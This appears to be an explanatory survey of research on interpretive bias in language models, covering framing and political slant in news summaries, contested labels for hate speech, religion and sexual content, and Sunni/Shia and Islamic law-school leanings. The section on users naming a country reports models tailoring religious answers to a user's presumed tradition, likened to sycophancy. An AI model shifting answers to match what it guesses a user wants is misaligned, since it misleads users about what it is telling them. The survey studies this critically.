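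The researchers examined 15,499 summaries from 27 systems, from GPT-2 and BART to GPT-4 and Claude. The articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC stories with one-sentence human summaries. Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, and the majority vote set its label. A summary counted as framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words, assigning blame or selecting facts that favoured one understanding.

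An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of the models' summaries, consulting a second expert about uncertain cases. The expert label was "framed" for 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had called framed, and for 16.3% of those it had called not framed. The researchers used these percentages to correct the jury's results:

Framing rate = 0.778F + 0.163(1 − F)

F is the share of a system's summaries that the jury called framed. If F is 60%, the corrected rate is about 53%. The correction assumes that the jury makes the same kinds of mistakes on every system and on human summaries, but the experts checked only model summaries, about 12 per system on average.

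Human summaries of political news had a framing rate of about 53%, and nearly all the larger models exceeded it. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Smaller models often had lower rates than people, but this is not necessarily a strength, because some of their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation clearly.

Systems fine-tuned on the human-written summaries in XSum had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. Within model families, larger versions tended to frame slightly less. These results suggest that the style a model learns matters more than its size, and that developers could reduce framing by choosing different training examples.

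Length may explain some of the difference between models and people. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, whereas the human summaries were single sentences. But the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19, so length is probably a small part of the explanation. A bigger limitation is that the study measures how often summaries contain framing without separating frames that models add from those that may come from the article. It also does not record which side a frame favours.

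### Do summaries drift towards the centre?

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how models change the political slant of the news they summarise. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that nine models drifted towards centrist framing. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found that 13 models gave too little space to the centre. The studies used different models and also differed in almost every other respect.

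| | Kennedy and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families |
| Input for each summary | One article, with a left, centre or right label | Several articles on one event, with equal numbers from left, centre and right outlets |
| What the score describes | One label for the whole summary | Shares of left, centre and right content |
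| Scorer | Gemini 3 Pro | A smaller BERT classifier, fine-tuned on news articles |
| Main result | Most misclassified summaries received the centre label | The centre share was 0.041 to 0.223, against an expected 0.33 |

Kennedy and colleagues asked each model to summarise 1,000 articles in four ways: faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled every summary. For the faithful summaries, its label matched the article's label only 38% to 44% of the time. The articles were split equally between left, centre and right, so a model whose summaries were all labelled centrist would have scored 33%.

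Much of this apparently strong drift could come from the scorer. In a separate test on 12,000 full articles, Gemini 3 Pro overused the centre label and, judging by its agreement score, matched the reference label only about 47% of the time. The figure for its own faithful summaries was 43.5%. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but summarising may have removed only a little of the slant that Gemini could detect in full articles.

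The summaries with a requested slant are better evidence. Gemini labelled 95% of Grok 4's summaries as left when Grok was told to write from the left, and 83% as right when it was told to write from the right. The figures were 85% and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 12% and 7% for Qwen 3, and most of the failures were labelled centre. Gemini could clearly recognise a strong slant, so many of the other models' summaries were probably milder than Grok's. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about partisan language, but they did not test this. Their result also shows how well models follow an instruction to take a side, which may differ from what they do by default.

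Huang and colleagues collected 181 news events, each covered by left, centre and right outlets, and asked models to summarise the articles on each event together. When an event had equal numbers of articles from each side, the summary should in principle have been a third left-leaning, a third centrist and a third right-leaning. The centre share ranged from 4.1% for a small Qwen model to 22.3% for the largest one. The overrepresented side varied by model. Gemma 3 27B produced 66% right-leaning content and 25% left-leaning, while the smallest Qwen model produced 54% left-leaning and 39% right-leaning.

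Both findings can be true of the same summary. A summary might have two sentences giving the Democrats' case for a bill and two giving the Republicans' case against it, all in calm language. A scorer that labels each sentence could report 50% left, 50% right and no centre. A judge that has to choose one label for the whole text would probably choose centre, because the sides balance. Huang and colleagues used their classifier on both single sentences and whole summaries. For whole summaries, they treated its confidence in each label as a share, which can still show a mixture that a single label would not.

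The number of input articles also matters. When a model condenses one partisan article, it may drop the most loaded language and produce a more neutral text. When it combines several articles, it might draw more on the partisan ones because they contain more distinctive arguments, while a centre outlet's report often repeats facts that all the outlets share. This would explain how models can use moderate wording and still neglect centrist sources, though neither study tested it.

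The classifier may also account for some or all of the low centre share. The expected figure of 0.33 comes from the outlets' ratings, whereas the observed figure comes from the classifier. If the classifier rarely labels text as centre, even a balanced summary would appear to lack centrist material. Running the classifier on the original articles would show how much of the gap is real. The ratings also describe outlets, not individual articles, and a left-leaning outlet can publish a neutral report. So the study gives good evidence that models differ, since the same classifier scored them all, but weaker evidence of how much centrist material they lose.

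The order of the articles made no significant difference in any of 195 tests, in apparent contrast to the European Parliament debates. One likely reason is that each event had about four articles, totalling fewer than 5,000 words, whereas a debate could have up to 70 speeches. The tests could also have missed an order effect. One measure, for example, was the gap between the most and least represented leaning. If a model always favoured the first article, that gap could stay the same whichever side came first.

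Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to reduce bias, and their effects varied by model. Step-by-step guidance on representing several viewpoints gave the most consistent improvement. Telling the model each publisher's political leaning reduced the quality of the summaries the most. None of the prompts did much to preserve the articles' attitudes towards the people and organisations in them, and the prompts tended to make the summaries mention fewer of these people and organisations.

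### Choosing and training for better summaries

Selecting from several drafts seems to work better than adding instructions, at least for summaries of one side's views. Ri and colleagues gave a model a set of opinion passages from the political left or right and asked it to summarise that side's position on a topic. They judged the summaries on two quantities:

Coverage = key points correctly included / all key points in the passages

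Faithfulness = key points correctly included / all key points in the summary

If the passages make four points and the summary includes two of them plus one point that the passages do not support, its coverage is 2/4 and its faithfulness is 2/3.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and compared a plain request for a summary with several alternatives. In reranking, the model wrote nine summaries, a second model scored them for coverage and faithfulness, and the researchers kept the best. They then used the scores for preference tuning, which trained the model to favour its higher-scoring summaries without needing people to rate the training examples.

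Human annotators scored the plain summaries at 0.347 for coverage and 0.642 for faithfulness. Reranking raised these scores to 0.410 and 0.673, and preference tuning with reranking raised them to 0.437 and 0.724. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own summaries, or having several copies debate, improved coverage a little but barely changed faithfulness. In automatic tests, neither method matched the tuned model's faithfulness, even with many more rounds.

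The average summary omitted 2.5 key points, down from 3.1, and included 1.7, up from 1.3. Unsupported points fell from 0.77 to 0.62 per summary. Even the best method left out more than half of what the annotators considered important. Some omissions are unavoidable in a short summary, and the annotators did not fully agree on which points mattered.

One of the paper's examples concerns left-wing criticism of Joe Biden's response to the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. The plain summary covered one of the three passages an annotator had highlighted, while the tuned model's summary covered all three. But the tuned model's summary also said that Biden's leadership style "may undermine democratic values", a claim that does not appear in the excerpts shown.

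The method also depends on the model that scores the drafts. If that model fails to detect a kind of argument, reranking will favour summaries that omit it, and preference tuning will train the summariser to omit it too. Each summary covers only one side, so good scores do not guarantee that a summary of the whole dispute would divide space fairly between the two sides. A developer could use the same approach for that task, but would first have to decide what a fair division is.

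## Sorting texts into disputed categories

Anyone who labels a text "hateful", "offensive", "political" or "religious" has to interpret both the text and the category, but a label has no room to mention a disagreement, as even a one-sentence summary does. Whether the sentence "Bankers are parasites" is hateful, for example, depends on how seriously the writer meant "parasites" and on whether hate speech includes attacks on people for their jobs. Two readers can understand the sentence in the same way and label it differently, or give it the same label for different reasons.

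### Sex acts in library books

Iowa's law against school library books that depict sex acts left districts to decide what counts as a depiction. Hagy (2023) reports in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books* that the Mason City district asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" The district removed any book for which ChatGPT answered "yes."

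The screening did not cover the entire catalogue, contrary to what Gur-Arieh and colleagues write. The assistant superintendent entered about 50 commonly banned titles, according to Pendharkar (2023) in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*. School Library Journal's *Iowa District Removes 19 Books* explains that administrators had already dropped books challenged for reasons other than sexual content.

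The Bible is a good test of the district's question. Genesis 19 says, without detail, that Lot's daughters get their father drunk and sleep with him. This passage counts if a "description" is any statement that a sex act took place, but not if a description requires detail. The Song of Songs is more sensual, but many Jewish and Christian interpreters read it as an allegory of God's love, so whether it depicts sex depends partly on the interpretive tradition. A separate Iowa law bars public schools from excluding religious books such as the Bible, so schools could not have removed it whatever the answer.

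A "yes" would group the Bible with an explicit novel, and a "no" would group it with cookery books. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish texts like this, which fall between two categories and could defensibly get either label, from texts that fit none of the available categories. A forced yes or no doesn't show that a text is of either kind. The researchers think a user needs a short explanation of why both labels are defensible.

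A bare label also hides simple mistakes. Buzz Bissinger, whose book *Friday Night Lights* was among the 19 that the district removed, asked ChatGPT whether it violated the new restrictions and got a "no". So did a reporter for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The conflicting answers don't make the book a borderline case. The district's question contained only a title, so ChatGPT may have misremembered the book, and a "yes" doesn't show whether the model interpreted "sex act" broadly or got the plot wrong.

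### What counts as political or religious

People disagree about milder labels too. In *Beyond the Link* (Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues, 2025), two people sorted 1,140 visits to news sites in five countries into political and non-political. They disagreed most over the economy, health and education. A story about hospital waiting times, for example, is political if the category includes public services, but perhaps not if it includes only parties and elections. The prompt for the models defined political content as "strictly related to politics", which leaves this question open. Llama 3.1 8B used the political label noticeably more often than the human coders. It was also the least accurate model in the study, so it may have classified the visits poorly rather than applied a broader definition of politics.

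*Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 880,000 sentences from the websites of nine environmental organisations, some religious and some secular. A list of religious terms drawn from handbooks on religion and ecology marked 2.4% of the sentences as religious, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4o mini and 1.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The models often excluded religious terms as merely descriptive, as with a sentence recalling a synagogue building its Sukkah, a hut for a Jewish festival, and a reading from the Koran at a mosque. The researchers had added an instruction to exclude descriptive references because their first prompt gave no definition, and GPT often counted such references as religious. But the models interpreted "descriptive" inconsistently. GPT counted a sentence as religious because it mentioned "Rev Bill", but not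 one about a chaplain living in a Franciscan friary, while Llama did the reverse.

Both models labelled the line "I look at the hills: where does my help come from?" as religious. Both explanations identified it as Psalm 121, and GPT's added that the line reflects a search for divine help. This difference could matter for other texts, because a rule based on sources would cover a biblical phrase in a secular speech, while a rule based on meaning might not. When a Christian group wrote of people who "cry to us for help", Llama chose "religious" and cited similar biblical passages, while GPT's explanation was that the text contained no explicitly religious idea. These explanations are only weak evidence of how the models decide, since a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its label.

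Beijen and colleagues consider "Mother Earth" and "sacred earth" religious, but GPT labelled only 34% of the 1,229 sentences containing "Mother Earth" as religious, and Llama 37%. The researchers suspect that the models associate religion mainly with organised faiths such as Christianity and Islam. For "sacred earth", GPT labelled 6 of 52 sentences as religious and Llama 39, a difference due to one sentence that appears 39 times. Llama labelled that sentence religious 35 times and GPT never did. Among the other 13 sentences, GPT labelled six as religious and Llama four.

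The copies are more useful as a test of consistency. Llama labelled four of those 39 identical sentences differently from the rest. Another sentence, about hearing Mother Earth's heart beat, appeared 12 times. GPT labelled it religious twice, and Llama did so seven times. The label for a borderline sentence can therefore depend partly on chance.

### Different definitions of hate speech

Laws, platforms and researchers define hate speech differently. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) warns that a detector trained under one definition may apply the wrong criteria under another. Without a supplied definition, a model has to rely on whatever concept it has learned.

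*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared these implicit definitions by giving seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hateful phrases, often followed by a call to act against the group. The researchers deliberately gave the systems no definition of hate speech. Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning hate speech was more likely.

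Mistral's moderation service gave attacks on "woke people" an average score of 0.94, compared with 0.54 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.42 from OpenAI's moderation service. For the same attacks on Christians, Mistral's service averaged 0.97 and OpenAI's 0.81. Mistral's service therefore scored attacks on the two groups almost alike, while OpenAI's scored attacks on Christians much higher. The difference in OpenAI's scores fits the company's written definition of hate, which lists religion but not political views (quoted in Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*).

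The systems also differed on friendly sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". With slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to almost 1, while those from OpenAI's service ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude apparently treated the slur as hateful in any context, whereas OpenAI's service gave more weight to the positive message, and people defend both views.

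The systems score text on different scales, so the gaps between their scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI's service appears to flag text as hateful from a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's only above 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would count as hateful only on OpenAI's. The patterns within each system's scores are better evidence that the definitions differ.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 published and AI-generated definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the characteristic under attack and any exceptions. They gave three small models definitions built from different combinations of these elements. Adding a definition made Llama 3 miss less hate speech but flag more harmless text, and made Mistral 7B flag less harmless text.

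Mistral often identified hate speech best with no definition, or with a definition of language that is merely offensive. The researchers infer that its built-in concept of hate speech resembles offensive language. This is doubtful, because offensive language is the broader category, so a model that confused the two should label too much text as hate speech, whereas Mistral more often missed hate speech. The changes in the models' errors are stronger evidence that the models started from different concepts, or at least used the same definition differently.

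All three models usually misclassified sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Llama 3, the best of the three, got about 94% of these cases wrong. No reasonable definition of hate speech covers that example, so labeling it as hate speech is an error rather than a rival reading.

### Whose labels the models share

Researchers have worried that models' labels reflect the views of majority groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four datasets that record who gave each label. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled every text three times, with a differently worded prompt each time. The researchers then checked whether each of the nine labels matched each human annotator's label.

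The table shows which annotators the models agreed with more often, after adjusting for the prompt, their other characteristics and how much people disagreed about the text. The study grouped women and non-binary people as "non-men", and all annotators who were not white as "non-white".

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality: toxicity of 299 social media posts | Non-men | Non-white | No college education |
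| POPQUORN: offensiveness of 1,500 online comments | Non-men, for GPT-4o mini only | White | No college education |
| POPQUORN: politeness of 3,718 emails | Non-men* | White* | College education* |
| Wikipedia: toxicity of 2,095 editors' comments | Men | No data | No significant difference |

*Some of the differences for politeness were not statistically significant.

No group had the highest agreement with the models in every dataset. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on the NLPositionality posts. Within each dataset, the three models mostly agreed more with the same group, which suggests that the direction of the difference depends more on the texts, the task or the annotators than on the model.

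The differences were also small, with estimated probabilities of agreement ranging from 0.46 to 0.55. These appear to be regression coefficients converted into probabilities, in which case 0.5 means no difference between the groups. The largest gap would then be like agreeing with 70% of one group's labels and about 74% of the other's.

Disagreement among the annotators was by far the strongest predictor. Brown and colleagues measured it with normalised entropy:

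H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) / ln n

Here p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x, and n is the number of labels. With two possible labels, the entropy H is 0 if all annotators agree, about 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. The models agreed with a given annotator less often when entropy was higher.

Much of this result is arithmetic. If ten people split nine to one, a model's label can match the choice of nine of them, but if they split five to five, it can match only five. The result shows that a single label leaves out more people the more they disagree, but it does not show that contested texts are difficult for models.

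The study is good evidence against the claim that models' labels are consistently closer to those of one broad demographic group, but it does not rule out bias on particular kinds of language. "Non-white" combines people who may disagree with one another, and an average over hundreds of posts can hide a large gap on a few. In the NLPositionality data, some of the disagreement between people and models may also come from a difference in the task, because people judged posts by a narrow standard of hate speech while the models labeled them for toxicity.

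Reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted community now use among themselves with pride or affection, are one such kind of language. Chance and Chang tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the targeted community labelled each post. None of the systems' labels reliably matched the community's, and all the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A model can therefore treat broad groups about equally on average and still misinterpret how one community speaks.

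### Publishing the definition

An organisation can start by defining its label in writing, with exceptions and examples, and giving the same definition to the model and to everyone the label affects. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) uses the term "operationalisation" for turning an abstract aim into rules that people or models can apply. Iowa's districts could have written that a book counts only if it portrays a sex act in some detail. The story of Lot's daughters would then probably not count, and anyone who objected would know which rule to dispute.

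The benefit depends on how much of the system users can see. Meta's LlamaGuard 3, for example, uses a public definition of hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics. A user whose friendly use of a reclaimed slur gets flagged can point out that it neither demeans nor dehumanises anyone. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, reports whether a request is harmful but not which category it falls under, so the user cannot tell which rule to dispute.

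A definition can also make the labels worse. On one hate speech test, Llama 3 scored 84.8 out of 100 without a definition and 76.7 with the one written for that test, although Melis and colleagues suspect the model had seen the test in training. Chance and Chang found that explicit definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions. The public may therefore believe that a model follows a published definition when the definition has mainly changed the model's explanations.

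Defining a term may settle which meaning applies, but it leaves borderline questions open, such as how much detail counts as a portrayal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that people with different aims sometimes cooperate because a shared term is vague, and a precise definition may end that useful compromise by showing them that they never agreed. People who want to evade a published rule can also use it to learn what to avoid.

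### Keeping every label

Suppose five people label a post and three call it offensive. Datasets usually record "offensive" and discard the other two labels. A dataset could instead record that 60% chose "offensive", along with who the annotators were. Someone using the data could then treat the post differently from one that all five found offensive, and check whether the two who disagreed belonged to the community the post was about.

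Chance and Chang used posts from IYKYK, a dataset that keeps every annotator's label. They worked with both a yes/no version and a continuous one that preserved some of the annotators' disagreement.

The main drawback is that several annotators have to read every text. Five are too few for a precise estimate, since a three-to-two split is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the wider community finding the post offensive. More annotators would narrow the range but expose more people to abusive material. Recording annotators' backgrounds also raises privacy concerns.

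Running a model many times is cheaper than asking many people, but it is not a substitute. The 12 labels GPT gave the Mother Earth sentence show how unstable its answer is, not what share of people consider the sentence religious.

The proportions also depend on whom the organisation asks. The majority of a general panel and the majority of a panel of community members might disagree about a reclaimed slur, and someone has to choose between them. A library that learns that 60% of readers think a book depicts a sex act still has to decide whether to remove it, although it can now require more than a bare majority for removal.

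### Rewording the policy

Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend finding borderline cases automatically with a method described by Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI. An organisation writes several paraphrases of its policy, and a model judges each text against all of them. The system keeps the label if the verdicts agree and sends the text to a person if they conflict. A conflict also suggests that the policy may need clearer wording.

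A platform that uses five paraphrases needs five times as many model judgements. If it checks a million posts a day and the verdicts conflict on 2% of them, people have 20,000 posts to review each day.

The method can also miss contested texts. Brown and colleagues found that switching between equivalent prompts affected agreement less than the choice of model did, and much less than disagreement among people did. A model may give the same verdict on every paraphrase of a policy that half the public would apply differently. It may also be consistently wrong, as Llama 3 nearly always was about people who condemn hate speech. For the Bible, it would be more revealing to write out the rival readings of Iowa's law, with one version that counts any mention of a sex act and another that requires detail. The two versions would probably, and rightly, produce conflicting verdicts.

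A human reviewer does not guarantee a better answer either. In a 2024 talk published in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), Willner recalled asking 12 Facebook employees with a year's experience to decide independently which images to report as child sexual abuse. They agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner added that moderators can work with a policy of perhaps five or six pages, and that Airbnb's outsourced safety staff stayed about nine months on average. In the version Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, the conflicting cases therefore go to the people who write the policy, who can change its wording as well as choose a label.

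## Scripture and religious law

Religious communities have argued over their texts for centuries and written down the competing readings, so researchers can often tell which tradition a model's answer follows. It is harder to tell whose reading a label like "hateful" reflects. Most of the experiments concern Islam, and a few concern the Bible.

### What divides the traditions

Sunni and Shia Muslims share the Qur'an but disagree about who had the authority to lead the community after Muhammad died in 632. Sunnis, who make up about 85% of Muslims, accept Abu Bakr, whom the early community chose as its first caliph. Shia Muslims hold that leadership belonged to Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, and then to Ali's descendants, the imams. This dispute affects how each side uses hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. The two sides have different collections, and Sunnis generally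 trust all of Muhammad's companions as sources, while Shia scholars do not.

Most Sunnis follow one of four schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which recognise one another as valid. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how they differ. Muhammad once held a funeral prayer for the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia, who had died far away. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools conclude that Muslims should pray for an absent person too. The Hanafi and Maliki schools know the same story but regard that prayer as a special privilege of the Prophet. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools reply that anyone who claims such a privilege needs evidence for it.

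Christian denominations also share most of their scripture but disagree about what it means. At the Last Supper, Jesus calls the bread "my body". Catholics believe that the bread of the Eucharist becomes Christ's body, while Baptists usually take the words symbolically. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) sorts Christian doctrines into core beliefs such as the Trinity, serious disagreements between churches such as baptism, and less certain matters such as the details of the end times. Chao acknowledges that this ranking comes from Protestant teaching. Catholic and Orthodox Christians see the sacraments and the ordination of priests as part of what defines the Church, so calling these matters "secondary" favors the Protestant view.

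Chao calls answers that ignore such differences "tradition-flattening." A model might answer a Catholic as if they were an evangelical, or imply that a disputed question has only one faithful answer.

### Sunni and Shia answers

*SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models lean towards Sunni or Shia Islam, the religion's two main branches. Two specialists wrote 88 questions in Hindi on points where Sunni and Shia teaching differ. The team translated the questions into English with Google's software and corrected the translations by hand. Each question had one Sunni and one Shia answer, and 15 models had to choose between them.

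One question is whether, according to Islam, all of Muhammad's companions were just. The Sunni answer is yes and the Shia answer is no. A scholar would probably reply that the two branches disagree, but the models did not have that option.

In English, the models split almost evenly. Llama 4 Scout gave the highest share of Shia answers, at 56.5%, while Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B gave the highest share of Sunni ones, at 57%. The researchers report that most models leaned Sunni in Hindi. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering raised the share of Sunni answers in English for all 15. The table shows the percentage of Sunni answers from six of the models.

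| Model | English | Hindi | English, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0 | 75.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.4 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 43.5 | 49.6 | 55.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 50.4 | 45.3 | 62.8 |

### Which leanings could be chance

With only 88 questions, a model that has no leaning will rarely score exactly 50%. The 95% margin of error around an even split is:

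1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 88) ≈ 0.104

A model with no leaning would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 such tests. All 15 English results without step-by-step reasoning fall in this range. Of the Hindi results in the table, only Llama 3.2 3B's 75% is clearly outside it. Qwen's 60.8% is just outside, but with 15 models, one result like that is unsurprising even if none of them leans either way.

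The margin of error is calculated as if the 88 questions were a sample of all the questions that divide Sunnis and Shia. A reader who cares only about these 88 can ignore it, but cannot then conclude from the results that a model leans towards one branch in general.

In the step-by-step results, all 15 models leaned Sunni, nine of them by more than the margin. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of Sunni texts in the training data, but did not test this explanation. Many current models reason before they answer, so these results may be closer than the even splits to what users now get.

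The claim about Hindi is weaker. Maheshwari and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o favoured Shia answers in English and switched to Sunni ones in Hindi. They checked this with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where a model's answer changed with the language. For DeepSeek-V3, 14 answers changed from Shia to Sunni and 19 from Sunni to Shia. For GPT-4o, the counts were 17 and 22. Both models therefore moved slightly towards Shia answers in Hindi, which contradicts the percentages in the table.

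Across all 15 models, 221 changes were towards Sunni answers and 240 were towards Shia ones. Three models individually showed a statistically significant shift: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B towards Sunni answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards Shia ones. None of these shifts would remain significant after a standard correction for running 15 tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003, since the smallest p-value was 0.0135.

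These counts show that individual answers were unstable. GPT-4o gave a different answer in Hindi to 39 of the 88 questions, and Gemma 2 9B to 42. Choosing at random between the two answers in each language would produce about 44 differences. Grok 4 Fast was much more consistent, changing only 15 answers. For a user, this instability may matter more than a small overall leaning, because the same question can get the Sunni answer in one language and the Shia answer in the other.

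Some of the changes may have nothing to do with language, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Asking it repeatedly in one language would show how much its answers vary. Maheshwari and colleagues do not report how many times they asked each question, or the temperature, a setting that controls this variation. Many of their percentages are impossible with one valid answer to each of 88 questions. For example, 49 Shia answers would be 55.7% and 50 would be 56.8%, but Llama 4 Scout's reported score is 56.5%. The researchers may have left out some answers or averaged several runs. ZeMKI's *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), a collection of models' answers in the roles of six Christians and six Muslims, has ten outputs for every combination of role, model and method of access. Researchers can use such repeated outputs to measure how much the answers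 vary before they look for other effects.

The order of the options could also have affected the results. All four sample questions in the paper list the Shia answer first, and the researchers do not mention shuffling the options. If the whole test had this order, a model that tended to choose the first option would appear to lean Shia.

A model could score exactly 50% overall without being neutral, because it could consistently take the Shia side on history and the Sunni side on ritual. Averaged over the 15 models, 62.2% of the English answers about history and faith were Shia, while 58% of those about fasting, pilgrimage and marriage were Sunni. These leanings partly cancel out in the total. The topic figures are uncertain, since each topic has only about 18 questions if the five are similar in size.

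### When the user names a country

The largest effect in SectEval came from adding one sentence to the prompt, "I am from [Country]." In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 9.1% Sunni answers to a user from Iran, where most people are Shia, and 64.4% to a user from Saudi Arabia, where most are Sunni. This difference of about 55 points is well outside the margin of error of roughly 12. Grok 4 Fast changed even more in Hindi, from 8.9% to 80%. Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed in Hindi, giving 77.8% Sunni answers for Iran and 80% for Saudi Arabia.

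When no country was given, Claude split nearly evenly, choosing the Sunni answer 54.1% of the time. This was much closer to its result for Saudi Arabia than to its result for Iran. Ignorance does not explain the split, because Claude chose the Shia answer about 91% of the time when the country was Iran, so it could evidently tell which answer was which.

It is less clear why the Saudi figure was only 64.4%. With two options, a model that can identify the Shia answer can also identify the Sunni one. This pattern could arise if the model favored the first option and the Shia answers usually came first, or if some of the Sunni answers were badly worded. Rerunning the test with the options reversed would help distinguish these explanations.

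Nationality is also only a rough guide to a person's religious tradition. Iran has Sunni citizens and Saudi Arabia has Shia ones, and a Sunni who mentioned being Iranian would mostly have received Shia answers. As with sycophancy in political answers, the user might not realise that a personal detail had changed the reply.

### Preferences among the four law schools

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour particular schools of Sunni law. The benchmark has 10,013 Arabic questions about the Qur'an, hadith and law. In 800 of these, the model must choose the ruling on a topic from four options, each of which is the correct ruling of a different school. The prompt still told the model to select the correct answer. The researchers randomised the order of the options and set the temperature to 0 so that each model's answers would be repeatable.

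If a model had no preference, it would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling about 32% to 33% of the time. To test whether such differences could be chance, the researchers used the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of times the model chose a school, and E is the number expected without a preference, which is 200 for each school if all 800 questions count. A larger total is less likely to arise by chance. After correcting for testing 26 models, the researchers found a significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5, with a χ² of 16.06.

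This is hard to reconcile with the figure for GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, it chose the Hanbali ruling about 285 times. Even if it split the other 515 answers equally among the remaining schools, its χ² would be about 48, three times Claude's. The researchers may have used fewer questions for the test, or one of the figures may be wrong. The results suggest that preferences vary between models, but they do not establish how many models have a preference.

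Abdelaal and colleagues think the Arabic models may prefer the Hanafi school because of training data from the Gulf, where they say the Hanafi school predominates. This is doubtful, because the Hanbali school dominates in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and the Hanafi school is most common in places such as Turkey and South Asia. They also found that more accurate models tended to choose more evenly among the schools, though the correlation was modest (−0.38).

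A preference for one school could mislead a user even if every answer is correct. A Maliki Muslim who asks for "the ruling" and receives the Hanbali one gets a correct statement of Sunni law, but may follow a rule that their own school does not teach.

### When the question names a school

The user can avoid this by naming the school, if the model has learned its rulings. Atif and colleagues tested this with FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions about worship, marriage, charity and related duties. Each question has an answer for all four schools in Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. Because the prompt specifies the school, the test measures how well models report other people's readings. The 800 questions in IslamicMMLU measure the models' defaults instead.

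GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six models, gave a fully correct answer to 46% of the English questions and 28% of the Arabic ones. The share of completely wrong answers was similar, at 17% in English and 19% in Arabic. Most of the difference came from answers graded partly correct, a category that could include a correct answer with extra relevant information. The drop in fully correct answers therefore does not necessarily mean that users got more false rulings in Arabic.

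In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of the Hanafi questions but only 37% of the Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect that Hanafi material is more common online, especially on large question-and-answer sites. Errors in the answer key could also contribute by making correct answers look wrong. The researchers know the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so the other schools' entries may contain more errors. But a faulty key should produce a similar gap in Arabic, where the gap was only four points for GPT-4o, though it was 14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

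GPT-4o wrote the study's questions and answers from the source encyclopedia and graded the models' answers, including its own. People checked the questions and a sample of the grades, but GPT-4o may still have had an advantage over the other models. Abdelaal and colleagues raise a similar concern about using answers generated by a single model.

### Declining to answer

A wrong ruling can lead someone to break a religious duty, and Islamic jurists have long respected scholars who admit the limits of their knowledge. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. To test whether models would abstain, they gave them 48 of the questions in each language. They told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail if they didn't.

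In Arabic, Gemini abstained from about 90% of the questions and answered nearly all the rest correctly. In English, it abstained from 20% and got 40% wrong. GPT-4o never abstained in English and got about 45% wrong. With a stricter prompt, which added that the researcher would be imprisoned and fined for mistakes, GPT-4o abstained from 38% of the Arabic questions but still answered 30% incorrectly. Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, abstained from 84% in Arabic and 4% in English.

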